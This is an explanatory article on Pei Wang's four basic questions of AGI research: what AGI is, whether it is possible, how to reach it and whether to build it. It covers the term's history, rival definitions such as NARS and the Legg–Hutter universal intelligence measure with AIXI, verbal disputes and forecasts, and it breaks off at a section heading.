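# The four basic questions of AGI research: what AGI is, whether it is possible, how it could be reached, and whether it should be built

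## The origin and wording of the four questions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine whose intelligence is not confined to one kind of task. People agree on little beyond that loose description, and they even disagree about whether such a machine already exists. In the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Pei Wang of Temple University sorts these disputes into four questions that he thinks every researcher in the field needs to answer: what AGI is, whether it is possible, what the most plausible route to it is, and whether people should build it even once they know how.

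Some terms are easy to confuse with AGI. Artificial intelligence (AI), in the broad sense, covers any computer system that does work for which people need intelligence. Narrow AI is a system for one task or domain. A chess program, for example, may beat every human player but be unable to translate a sentence. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost all cognitive work. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, and often other data, to predict what comes next. Engineers then train it further to make it useful.

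A system's generality is distinct from its capability. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, September 2026) illustrates this with the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first LLMs, which were general but could barely form a sentence. Many people now conflate AGI with superintelligence, so two people arguing about whether AGI has arrived may mean different things by the term.

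### From thinking machines to special-purpose systems

John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who helped found AI in the 1950s, wanted to build a thinking machine with abilities comparable to those of the human mind. Newell and Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, and Japan's Fifth Generation project later set out to build a new kind of intelligent computer. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 collection on AGI theory, Wang and Goertzel count both among the attempts that missed their original goals. Partly because of such disappointments, mainstream researchers moved in the 1970s and 1980s to special-purpose systems and to studying single mental functions.

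Researchers disagree about whether this was a loss. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook many AI students learn from, thought the field had become more rigorous, because researchers now built on existing theories and backed their claims with theorems or experiments. Wang and Goertzel grant the practical achievements but argue that the field broke into fragments that were hard to put back together, with no clear progress toward the original goal. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks human-level intelligence attracted most researchers for the field's first sixty years, and that the slow progress shows only how hard the goal is. He may well be right about what researchers privately hoped for, but few of them were building whole minds.

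The turn also made questions like Wang's unnecessary for most working researchers. Someone who wants to build a thinking machine has to define success, whereas a programmer who wants to beat a chess champion can use the definition in the rules of chess.

### A name and a field, 2001 to 2009

Calls for general-purpose systems returned in the mid-2000s. In the 2006 paper *Artificial Intelligence*, Wang complained that the field was not what it should be and urged it to return to systems that adapt to their environment. By then, a separate group was already forming around a book that Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, and his colleague Cassio Pennachin had begun to compile in 2001. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that the working title was "Real AI". He knew it would annoy people, so he asked friends by email for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked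 for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".

Goertzel did not love the term "artificial general intelligence", but he thought the alternatives were worse. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for roughly the same idea. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to people who built good narrow systems, and philosophers already used "strong AI" in discussing whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. "General intelligence" had the advantage of echoing the *g* factor, the common ability that psychologists believe IQ tests measure. Goertzel concedes that "general" is still a problem, since no real system will be equally good at everything.

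It turned out that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper from the University of Maryland. He named artificial general intelligence alongside molecular nanotechnology as a development with consequences far beyond the Pentagon's plans for future war. The earliest use Goertzel knows of is therefore in a paper about danger, while his own group adopted the phrase for a research programme.

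Springer published *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Goertzel and Pennachin, in November 2006 with a 2007 copyright date, so references disagree about the year. Around forty researchers met for a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. In the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel recalled that he had wanted, among other things, to make it easier to attract money and collaborators for his own projects. He also said that at the workshop he realized how many AI researchers kept quiet about their AGI ambitions to protect their reputations. The first full conference took place at the University of Memphis in 2008. The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* followed in 2009 and became mainly Wang's project. The organizers also set up an AGI Society.

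Goertzel's decision to open the conferences to any approach explains much about the shape of Wang's list. He told Muehlhauser that earlier discussions of human-level AI tended to tie the goal to one favoured method, and he wanted the conferences to separate the two. The members of such a community share little beyond a name for their goal, so they have to ask openly what the goal is and how to reach it. Wang uses these two questions as the axes of a table of thirteen projects, from a system modelled on the outer layer of the brain to ChatGPT.

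### The wording

Wang has stated the questions in two main texts. One is the online introduction, which he has maintained since 2007 and last updated in February 2026. The other is an older essay, *Four Basic Questions about Artificial Intelligence*, published as a guest article on the website of IIIM, a research institute in Iceland. Wang writes "AGI" in the introduction and "AI" in the essay, but the subject is the same, since he notes that in the essay he used "AI" in its original sense, the thinking machine.

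| Short name | Online introduction, 2026 text | Earlier essay | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | What is AGI, accurately specified? | What is AI? | Conceptual |
| Possibility | Is it possible to build the AGI as specified? | Can AI be built? | A matter of possibility |
| Route | If AGI is possible, what is the most plausible way to achieve it? | How to build AI? | Technical |
| Permission | Even if we know how to achieve AGI, should we really do it? | Should AI be built? | Moral |

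The long version is harder to remember than the short one but more precise. "As specified" ties the possibility question to a particular definition, so anyone who calls AGI impossible or inevitable must first say which AGI they mean. Wang orders the questions by dependencies of this sort. The long version also adds "we" to the permission question, whereas "Should AI be built?" leaves out who would build it. "We" could mean the researchers, a company or humanity as a whole, and the answer might differ for each. In the essay, Wang speaks of "we, the AI researchers" when he discusses responsibility for the consequences.

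The introduction has changed a little. In the outline of a talk he gave in Shanghai in June 2007, under the same title, Wang asks about "AI" throughout and looks for the "most efficient" way to achieve it, where the current text has "most plausible". Plausibility is the more modest standard, and it suits a field in which nobody had shown that any method worked, because efficiency can only be compared among methods that work. Wang also remarks in the 2007 outline that most researchers answer yes to the possibility and permission questions, and he spends the rest of it on the other two, while the current introduction discusses all four.

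The four questions differ in what could settle them. The question of what AGI is is conceptual, because it concerns which of several things the term should mean. An experiment cannot decide this, since researchers have to know what to measure before they run one. People instead argue that one definition is clearer, more useful, or closer to the ordinary meaning of "intelligence".

The question of whether AGI is possible combines two questions. AGI is possible in principle if neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out, and possible in practice if people could obtain the methods, data, time and hardware to build it. A philosopher's proof bears on the first question, while an estimate of computing costs bears only on the second.

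How AGI could be reached is a technical question, and the best evidence on it comes from working systems. Whether AGI should be built is a moral question that depends heavily on facts about its likely benefits and harms, but people who agree on all those facts can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, whose interests count, and who has the right to decide.

### Who answers them

Wang addressed his questions to researchers in the field, though he acknowledged in the essay that many other people have answers too. The AGI Society community consists of researchers involved in its conferences and journal, who work on very different designs and often began before today's methods became dominant. Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable models. The Star's *Tech companies want to build artificial general intelligence* (2024) called AGI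 the driving mission of OpenAI. Academic machine learning researchers study related methods, and some of them distrust the companies' announcements. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt pointed out in a Fortune report (2025) that the firms have made big investments which "have to pay off".

Philosophers ask what thinking and understanding are, and a few, including Hubert Dreyfus in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, have argued that computers can't think or understand. Safety researchers study how people could keep very capable AI under control. They often trace their concern to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that a machine far cleverer than any person could design still better machines. It would be the last invention people needed to make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it (quoted at length in jefftk, 2026, *Reading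 Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*).

Critics of the AGI goal doubt that the term refers to anything definite. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) describes it as a vague label that helps technology executives attract money and avoid accountability. The AI Now Institute argues that the promise of imminent AGI skews debates about AI's current effects on society.

The groups overlap. Legg, who gave the AGI Society community its name, later co-founded what is now a frontier company, and Goertzel once advised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organization.

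### Why "AGI" now often means a language model

For its first few years, the term was used mostly by the people who had adopted it. Fortune (2024) quotes Wang on what the added "G" was meant to signal: "We don't want to build tools. We want to build a thinking machine." From 2012, deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) began to produce striking results, and large companies described theirs as steps toward AGI. ChatGPT brought an LLM to the general public. In 2023, Microsoft researchers, who had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 because Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, called their paper on the model "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel's *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) calls that title controversial.

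Since then, people have made stronger claims. A commentary in *Nature* declared that LLMs already are AGI, which Salvaggio (2026) disputes in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither of them gave a definition or a test. Someone who follows AI through the news will have seen the term "AGI" almost entirely in connection with LLMs.

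Some of Wang's objections to this usage have held up better than others. In his 2023 essay *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?*, he accuses people of confusing a general-purpose technology with a general-purpose system. Deep learning can be used for Go, translation or image recognition, he argued, but each program made with it usually does only one of these or a few related things. That description fits AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, but it fits GPT-6 Astra poorly, since testers have run that model on software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work.

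The same essay predicted that such models would probably be of little use for problems beyond what people already agree on. That prediction now looks doubtful. In September 2026, according to the AGI Society, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model generated the proof and that the company then used Astra to formalize and verify it.

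Another objection concerns how LLMs reason. "A is C" follows from "A is B" and "B is C" whatever the letters stand for, so a system that truly reasons should do as well on strange subjects as on familiar ones. Wang saw ChatGPT do better on familiar ones and concluded that it imitates the way people talk when they reason. In a talk two years later, *Fundamental Limitations of Large Language Models in Reasoning*, Wang (2025) acknowledged that new versions usually repair particular failures. He held that the deeper problem remains, because an LLM learns a rule of inference as one more regularity, whereas a reasoning system has the rule built in and applies it automatically. Better scores do not refute this claim about mechanism, but they make it less clear what the missing mechanism would add.

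Wang's complaint about the word "AGI" doesn't depend on any of this. He distinguishes five aspects of the human mind that a machine might reproduce and three workable senses of "general", which makes fifteen possible meanings of AGI. LLMs fit one of them, roughly a machine that behaves like a person and can solve whatever people can solve. He accepts that meaning as legitimate and intuitive. He also has a stake, since his own system, NARS, fits a different meaning and gets far less attention. NARS reasons by fixed rules from whatever it has learned so far. But his complaint holds regardless of that stake, because people who use "AGI" to mean just "LLM" have already settled what AGI is and how to reach it without asking either question.

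## How the answer to one question constrains the next

Wang argues for asking the four questions in a fixed order. The definition has to come first because what people mean by AGI affects all their later answers. If AGI is impossible, it makes little sense to ask how or whether to build it. And if nobody knows how to build it, nobody needs to worry yet about whether they should. The claim about definitions is the strongest of these. The claim that the question of whether to build AGI can wait is the weakest, because it is about timing rather than logic.

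### Testing the order

Wang argues in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that people who disagree about what AI is are unlikely to agree on how to build it, or on which tests and milestones would show progress. For example, one team may try to copy the human brain while another tries to build a machine that behaves like a person. The first team could succeed completely without achieving the second team's goal, because human behavior depends on a human body and a human life as well as a brain. *AI as a Whole*, a summary for Wang's students, says more generally that the best way to reach one such goal is usually a poor way to reach the others.

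Researchers can start without agreeing on a definition. Wang points out that physics, chemistry and biology took shape gradually, without an agreed definition. He claims that every researcher still has a working definition, including those who consider discussing definitions a waste of time, because it shows in what they choose to build and how they test it.

Even if AGI is impossible, the idea of it can still guide research. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, is uncomputable, so nobody can build it. Yet Wang lists it among the active AGI projects, and its developers have constructed a modified version with limits on computing time and program length. Someone who is sure that AGI is impossible can also still object to attempts to build it, because those attempts could produce dangerous systems. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence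 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, point out that systems well short of AGI could be dangerous in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion.

Waiting until somebody knows a route to AGI before asking whether it should be built may leave too little time to decide. Sarma and colleagues warn that, if progress is fast enough, governments and companies may have to make their most important decisions before the evidence is available. Wang's argument for waiting also assumes that people can tell when they know a route, and researchers disagree about whether LLMs are one. Some people think the question of whether AGI should be built should come before all the others.

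### Wang's four answers as a chain

Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of a system to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system's knowledge is insufficient when it has no procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and its resources are insufficient when it doesn't have time to carry out such a procedure. An intelligent system in this sense has limited processing power, must handle tasks that arrive at any moment and have time limits, and can't reject a task because its content is new. A pocket calculator doesn't meet the definition, however fast it is, because it accepts only problems it already has a procedure for solving.

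Wang thinks such a machine is possible because his definition requires nothing impossible. People already live this way, and *A General Theory of Intelligence* adds that engineers can build computers that do so too. This conclusion comes easily because by "adapt" Wang means only that the system tries to use its past experience, whether or not this helps, so a system can be intelligent and still do badly. He avoids many arguments against the possibility of AGI by promising less than most people expect. In a 2022 lecture, he said that his own system, NARS, would not take over all human jobs or surpass special-purpose techniques.

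Wang needs more argument to get from the definition to the route. He gets there through a series of design decisions, which he later set out as one train of thought in *Intelligence* (2022). A system that meets unexpected problems can't have a ready-made algorithm for each of them, but a computer can only run algorithms. Wang therefore makes only the small steps algorithmic and lets the system combine them afresh for each problem. The steps then have to work in any subject, as rules of inference do, so he chooses a reasoning system.

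Most earlier reasoning systems started from axioms, statements treated as permanently true. Wang's system, NARS, can't do this because new experience may contradict any of its beliefs. Instead, it gives each belief a value for how well the evidence so far supports it, and revises that value as evidence comes in. It never has time to follow every line of reasoning to its end, so it divides its time among tasks by priority.

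The link between flexible steps and rules of inference is the weakest. Wang writes only that the situation "naturally suggests" a reasoning system, and he grants that NARS may not be the only way to realize his definition. A neural network that kept learning while in use might also adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. If so, someone could accept his definition and choose a quite different route to AGI.

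Wang thinks AGI should be built, but with care. The need for care follows from the definition. A system that is open to any new experience will pick up goals and beliefs that its designers did not choose, so they can't guarantee its morals in advance. They have to educate it, much as parents educate a child, and be ready for surprises. Wang's support for building AGI also depends on a separate judgment that the likely benefits outweigh this risk. Someone could accept Wang's account of the risk and still conclude that nobody should build such a system.

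The definition of intelligence also affects how dangerous AGI seems. If intelligence consists of the problems a system can solve, Wang thinks machines may well become more intelligent than people, since they keep solving more problems while human abilities stay roughly the same. If it consists of a set of principles, as he believes, then people who understand the principles well enough to build them into a machine can also understand the machine. He concludes that his definition rules out superintelligence. This is not very reassuring, because a programmer who understands every line of a chess program can still lose to it, and Wang accepts that his kind of machine might be more powerful than people at certain problems.

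### A chain from a different definition

Suppose AGI means a machine that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which is close to the definition in OpenAI's charter. People already do this work, so there is no obvious reason in principle why a machine couldn't. It is harder to say whether one could in practice, because the work includes nursing and plumbing as well as programming, and the machine has to be affordable. The definition doesn't restrict how the machine works inside, so the best route is whichever method does the most useful work. At present, that favors large trained models.

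The question of whether AGI should be built changes most under this definition. A machine that fits the definition could replace most paid workers, so anyone deciding whether to build it has to ask how those people would live. AI research is also valuable work, so the machine could probably help design its successors. Neither issue arises directly from Wang's definition, because a machine could satisfy it while being worse than most employees at everything.

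Consider two imaginary people, a computer scientist who uses Wang's definition and an economist who uses the economic one:

| Question | Computer scientist | Economist |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work |
| Possibility | Yes, with existing computers | Not in practice for decades, because robots cost too much |
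| Route | A reasoning system without axioms | Large trained models combined with robots |
| Permission | Yes, with care | Not until governments protect people who lose their jobs |

The computer scientist and the economist give different answers to all four questions. But she may agree with everything he says about a machine that can do most paid work, and he may see no harm in a modest machine that learns and reasons. In that case, their answers differ only because they define AGI differently. They may still disagree about what is worth building, and so about which machine should get the money and the talent.

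Some evidence suggests that definitions affect real advice in this way. Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. These two influences are hard to separate, because AGI would arrive sooner under a definition that is easier to meet.

### Where the order runs backward

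The human brain gives a reason to think AGI is possible, even without an exact definition of AGI. On most definitions people have general intelligence, and brains are physical systems, so a physical system can have it. This argument doesn't require knowing how to build AGI, but it shows only that AGI is possible in principle. Whether AGI is possible in practice is often a question that can't be settled before asking how it could be reached, because the most convincing evidence that people can build something is a method that works.

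Success along a route to AGI can also change its definition, as the success of LLMs did. Wang describes an older effect, quoting the saying that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Once a program solves a problem that only people could solve before, many people decide that the problem never needed intelligence, which makes the term harder to satisfy.

Someone can doubt that a particular route will lead to AGI and still think AGI is possible. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, argues that standard LLMs can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, sensory contact with it, and the ability to plan. Sarma and colleagues count him among the people who expect AGI to need new methods, and he has proposed one of his own. In 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Citing him as an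 opponent of AGI confuses the question of how it could be reached with the question of whether it is possible.

Even the question of whether AGI should be built can affect how it is defined. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that definitions of AGI involve value judgments, which people risk mistaking for technical questions. The economic definition, for example, leaves out most of the care that people give their own families, because nobody pays for it. A researcher who adopts this definition has already chosen which human abilities matter.

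Wang's order therefore works better for presenting a position than for arriving at one. Once readers know what kind of machine someone means by AGI, they can judge that person's other answers, even if the person worked them out in a different order.

### Telling verbal disputes from real ones

People who argue about AGI may not actually disagree, because the term has so many definitions. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) suggests that rival definitions may answer different questions that share a word. One person may be asking whether a machine thinks the way people do, while another may be asking whether it thinks as well as they do.

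In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. To test for this, the two sides stop using the word and try to state their disagreement without it. If they find a claim they still dispute, and settling it would settle at least part of the original argument, the dispute was at least partly real. If they can't find one, it was very probably about the word. When each side has a definition, they can also split the word in two. The computer scientist and the economist would use AGI₁ for a system that adapts and AGI₂ for one that does most paid work, and would soon find that they agree about both.

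The argument over Microsoft's "Sparks" paper is harder to classify because it was probably partly verbal and partly substantive. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that people largely agreed on what GPT-4 did but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence. By Chalmers's test, that would make the dispute verbal. But people who agree about what a model has done can still disagree about how well it will do on unfamiliar tasks, and they can state that disagreement without the word "AGI".

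Aguilera Briones also applied several definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychological testing or how efficiently a system learns. The result under the economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. The evidence used dates from 2024 and 2025, and Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the individual verdicts may not hold today. The exercise still shows that people can accept the same facts about a system and disagree about whether it is AGI.

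The test can also expose false agreement. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) warns that a shared term can make people think they share a goal when they don't. A company and a government might both promise to support AGI and find out only later that the company meant a scientific assistant and the government meant a replacement for half its civil service.

Agreeing on a definition of AGI would not settle every dispute. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) traces much of the confusion about whether AGI is near, possible or already here to unstated definitions. But it also argues that pursuing AGI directly is premature under any definition, because the abilities it would depend on are not ready. Whether they are ready is a question about existing systems, whichever definition of AGI is used.

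A verbal dispute can still be important. Chalmers gives the example of contracts, where people must settle what a word covers before they know who owes what. Some contracts make rights depend on whether AGI has arrived. Chalmers also makes an exception for very basic words. If a language had no moral word except "good", its speakers couldn't restate their moral disagreements without it, but the disagreements would still be real. So people can safely drop "AGI" from the question of whether they should build it, but dropping "should" might hide what they disagree about.

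People can address the permission question well without using the word "AGI". Aguilera Briones accepts that research on how systems behave and what risks they pose can go ahead without it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have written safety policies that require stronger protections when a model gains certain dangerous abilities, whether or not anyone calls the model AGI.

### Disagreement about dates

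The test is useful for forecasts, because people often repeat the date without the definition. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the apparent disagreement over when AGI will arrive to differing definitions, though "much" is a judgment rather than a measurement. The review compiles other people's forecasts, and language models drafted most of its text under the direction of researchers who checked it.

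In its clearest example, a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labor until 2045. The computer scientist means that by 2030 some company will have a system that can do most valuable work as well as people. The economist means that such systems will not have changed employment much before 2045. Both may be right, because reorganizing an economy around a new machine can take decades. American manufacturing became more productive only two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. Software can spread much faster, so the delay might be far shorter for AI, but the two predictions would still be about different things.

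Other gaps are harder to explain by definitions alone. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labor, the median date was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires businesses to use the machines as well as developers to build them. But Aguilera Briones describes the survey's earlier milestone as a machine that does every task both better and more cheaply than human workers. It seems unlikely that employers would keep paying more for worse work for 69 years. Question wording probably accounts for some of the gap. Sarma and colleagues report that it can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

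Forecasting websites have to do some of the restating themselves, because someone must eventually decide whether a prediction came true. Metaculus, which collects forecasts from the public, sets specific conditions for AGI that are easier to meet than those in many definitions. Its median forecast in early 2026 was about 2033. Comparing that with 2047 means comparing different targets and different groups of forecasters, who answered more than two years apart.

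Plenty of disagreement remains once people have sorted out the definitions. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They trace what is left to three issues, all of which people can describe without mentioning AGI:

- Will existing kinds of neural network, given more computing power and data, learn to handle tasks unlike those in their training? Results from much larger training runs would be the best evidence.
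- How quickly will employers and public institutions reorganize their work around very capable systems? Current figures fit both a fast and a slow answer, so this may stay open until such systems exist.
- Once AI does most of the work of AI research, will its abilities grow over months, over years, or more slowly still because of shortages of hardware, data or ideas? The share of research that AI already does is the most direct evidence, but the companies keep most of those figures private.

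Wang writes that, without agreement on a definition, claims that AGI has arrived or will arrive in a given year are "only personal opinions". That is fair to most such claims, but too harsh on a forecaster who names the tasks, the standard of performance and the date, because others can then check whether the forecast was right.

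## What AGI is: definitions by principle and by aspect of the mind

Nearly every definition of AGI starts from the human mind, the only example of general intelligence that almost everyone accepts. The definitions differ on which features of the mind a machine must share, and Wang's five aspects are a way to sort them.

### Five ways to resemble a mind

| Aspect | Reason for choosing it | Example | Difficulty |
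|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The brain produces intelligence, so a machine should copy the brain | Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a model of the brain's outer layer | Some biological details may be irrelevant or impossible to copy |
| Behavior | People show their intelligence in how they act | ChatGPT; the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation | Human behavior also has psychological and social causes that a machine may not need |
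| Capability | People judge intelligence by the problems someone can solve | AlphaGo; IBM's question-answering system Watson | No particular problem defines intelligence, and special-purpose solutions are inflexible |
| Function | A mind learns, reasons, plans and perceives, so a machine should too | Soar, a cognitive architecture (a fixed design of memories and processes meant to support all of a mind's functions) | Techniques for separate functions are hard to combine |
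| Principle | Intelligence is a form of rationality that a few general rules might capture | NARS; AIXI | The mind may be too varied for a single theory |

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang makes the differences more precise by describing a person or a machine in terms of its perceptions, internal states, and actions. A structural copy has to match a person in all three, while a behavioral copy has to match only the perceptions and actions. A machine that copies human capability only has to give humanlike solutions to certain problems.

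A function, such as planning a route, turns one problem into one solution. A principle is broader, because it connects everything a system has experienced with everything it does. A person raised in Peru and a person raised in Japan speak different languages, but they learned them in much the same way. A machine could also learn that way and still behave differently from both people, because its experience would be different.

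Many researchers hope that these approaches will eventually fit together, like the reports of the blind men who each touched a different part of an elephant. Wang prefers a comparison from the Chinese poet Su Shi, who wrote that Mount Lu looks like a range from one side and a cliff from another. Joining these views together would not produce the mountain. LLMs don't fit neatly into one category. Wang classifies ChatGPT under behavior, which fits how it learned from human text, but most of its users care about capability.

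### Four readings of "general"

Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that by "general" they meant only that a system could learn to solve problems in any domain if it had the right experience. Critics of AGI sometimes take the word to mean that a system can solve every problem, but according to Wang, no AGI researcher has ever proposed this.

A more common definition, and the one LLMs fit, is that an AGI can solve every problem people can solve. Critics object that this definition takes humans as the standard and considers only outward behavior.

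Under a mathematical definition, an AGI can solve every problem that any computer could solve, including proofs too long for a person to read in a lifetime. The definition is exact, and AIXI fits it, but nobody can build a machine that does.

NARS fits the definition of an AGI as a system that can *try* to solve any problem it can represent. Given an unfamiliar game and thirty seconds to move, such a system has to make a reasonable attempt, but it may lose. Wang concedes that people find this definition vague and unintuitive. It is also too easy to satisfy by itself, since a program that answers every question at random is trying in some sense. The definition is useful only if it is combined with an explanation of what makes an attempt intelligent.

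### What makes a definition good

Wang takes his criteria for definitions from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who in 1950 wanted to replace the everyday notion of probability with a more precise one. In Wang's version, a good definition stays close to common usage, draws a sharp boundary, leads to fruitful research and is as simple as possible. He applies these criteria to working definitions, which researchers adopt to give themselves a goal, rather than to dictionary definitions, which only record how people already use a word.

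A definition of intelligence departs too far from common usage if it excludes ordinary people or includes every sorting program. It must also allow for intelligent animals and aliens, and Wang rates definitions based on structure or behavior lower for this reason. Similarly, engineers who insisted on flying the way birds do would have rejected most aircraft. Alan Turing conceded that a machine might think very differently from people, and he offered his test as sufficient but not necessary evidence of thinking.

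Defining AI by capability makes it hard to draw a sharp boundary around the field. If solving any problem counts, AI covers all of computer science, but if the problem has to be one that only people can solve, the boundary moves each time a program succeeds. Definitions by function have led to much useful research, but researchers specified each function in isolation, and their programs often rest on conflicting assumptions. Wang prefers to define AI by principles because a few of them might explain many features of the mind.

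He admits that the criteria can conflict and that researchers weigh them subjectively. Fruitfulness is now the hardest criterion for him to meet, because since he published this ranking in 2019, the most capable systems have come from companies that judge their models mainly by what they can do. The right weights also depend on what a definition is for. Aguilera Briones, who also works in Carnap's tradition, wants definitions that public institutions can rely on, and therefore also asks who wrote a definition, who gains from it and who may revise it.

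### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Wang defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. He developed this definition by contrasting intelligence with ordinary computing. To solve a problem by computation, a programmer specifies the right output for each input, finds an algorithm that produces it, and runs the algorithm. This fails when nobody can specify the right output, when no algorithm is available, or when the algorithm is too slow. A doctor whose patient has an unfamiliar illness may face all three problems and still have to act before the patient gets worse.

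Herbert Simon had already described human choice as "bounded rationality", meaning that people make do with limited time and information. Wang asks for more, because a system with limited resources could still limit itself to tasks it can handle.

On this view, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as an animal's instinct. Fixed abilities are often better, since they are simpler and more efficient in a stable environment. In a completely unpredictable environment, neither instinct nor intelligence helps. Intelligence has the advantage only when the environment changes slowly enough for past experience to remain a guide.

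Intelligence comes in degrees. One system is more intelligent than another if it can acquire knowledge in more forms, reorganize it in more complicated ways, or adapt more efficiently. But these comparisons don't produce a score. *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) points out that people can sometimes compare things they can't measure. Intelligence may have no natural unit, and some pairs of systems may not be comparable, for instance if one learns from more kinds of experience and the other learns faster.

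The definition has drawn several objections in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, complains that Wang set out to define AI but defined only intelligence, and that his definition is really a theory of intelligence. The first complaint seems minor, since Wang could add that people built the system. The second matters more, because a theory can be false. Wang can answer that he is choosing a research goal, but then the definition by itself is not evidence that human minds work this way.

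A different reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role. By Wang's definition, a system that keeps adjusting to its experience is intelligent even if it keeps failing. But people usually judge animals and human experts by whether they succeed, and call a crow clever because it gets the food.

### A score over all computable environments

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence solely by success. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". They then expressed this definition mathematically.

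An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. Chess is an environment in this sense, and so is a game of guessing how coins will land. The total reward in any environment can't exceed 1. The intelligence of an agent π, written Υ(π), is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself will do.

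Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Some such weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose this one because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but that answer would be marked wrong on a test. Giving simple environments more weight favors agents that expect simple patterns.

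The formula ranks some machines sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude program that only remembers which actions brought rewards scores higher. Nobody knows how people would score, but Legg and Hutter suspect that the human brain, which is largely specialized for processing information from the human senses, might not do especially well.

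Average reward also differs from success on a particular occasion. In one of their examples, a stranger repeatedly offers someone a ten-dollar note, which they get if they say yes. By the thirteenth offer, yes is clearly the intelligent answer, even though, unknown to the person, it will get them shot. Wang would agree, since he too judges a decision by the experience the system had when it made it.

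### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score, and Hutter had described it before he and Legg wrote down the measure. AIXI starts with every program that might be generating its environment and gives shorter ones more weight. It drops any program whose predictions conflict with what has happened so far. Then it works through all possible futures under the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

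No computer can do this. To find the shortest program that produces a given result, a computer would have to rule out all the shorter ones, and some of those may run for a very long time without producing anything. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI's actions as "limit-computable", meaning that an ordinary program could make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but nobody could tell when it had settled. Even if a computer could find the shortest programs, Legg and Hutter acknowledge that working through all the possible futures would be hopeless in practice.

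The score is uncomputable for the same reason. Legg and Hutter don't regard this as a fault in the definition. They point out that mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every regularity. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the score into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

### How a change of programming language reverses a ranking

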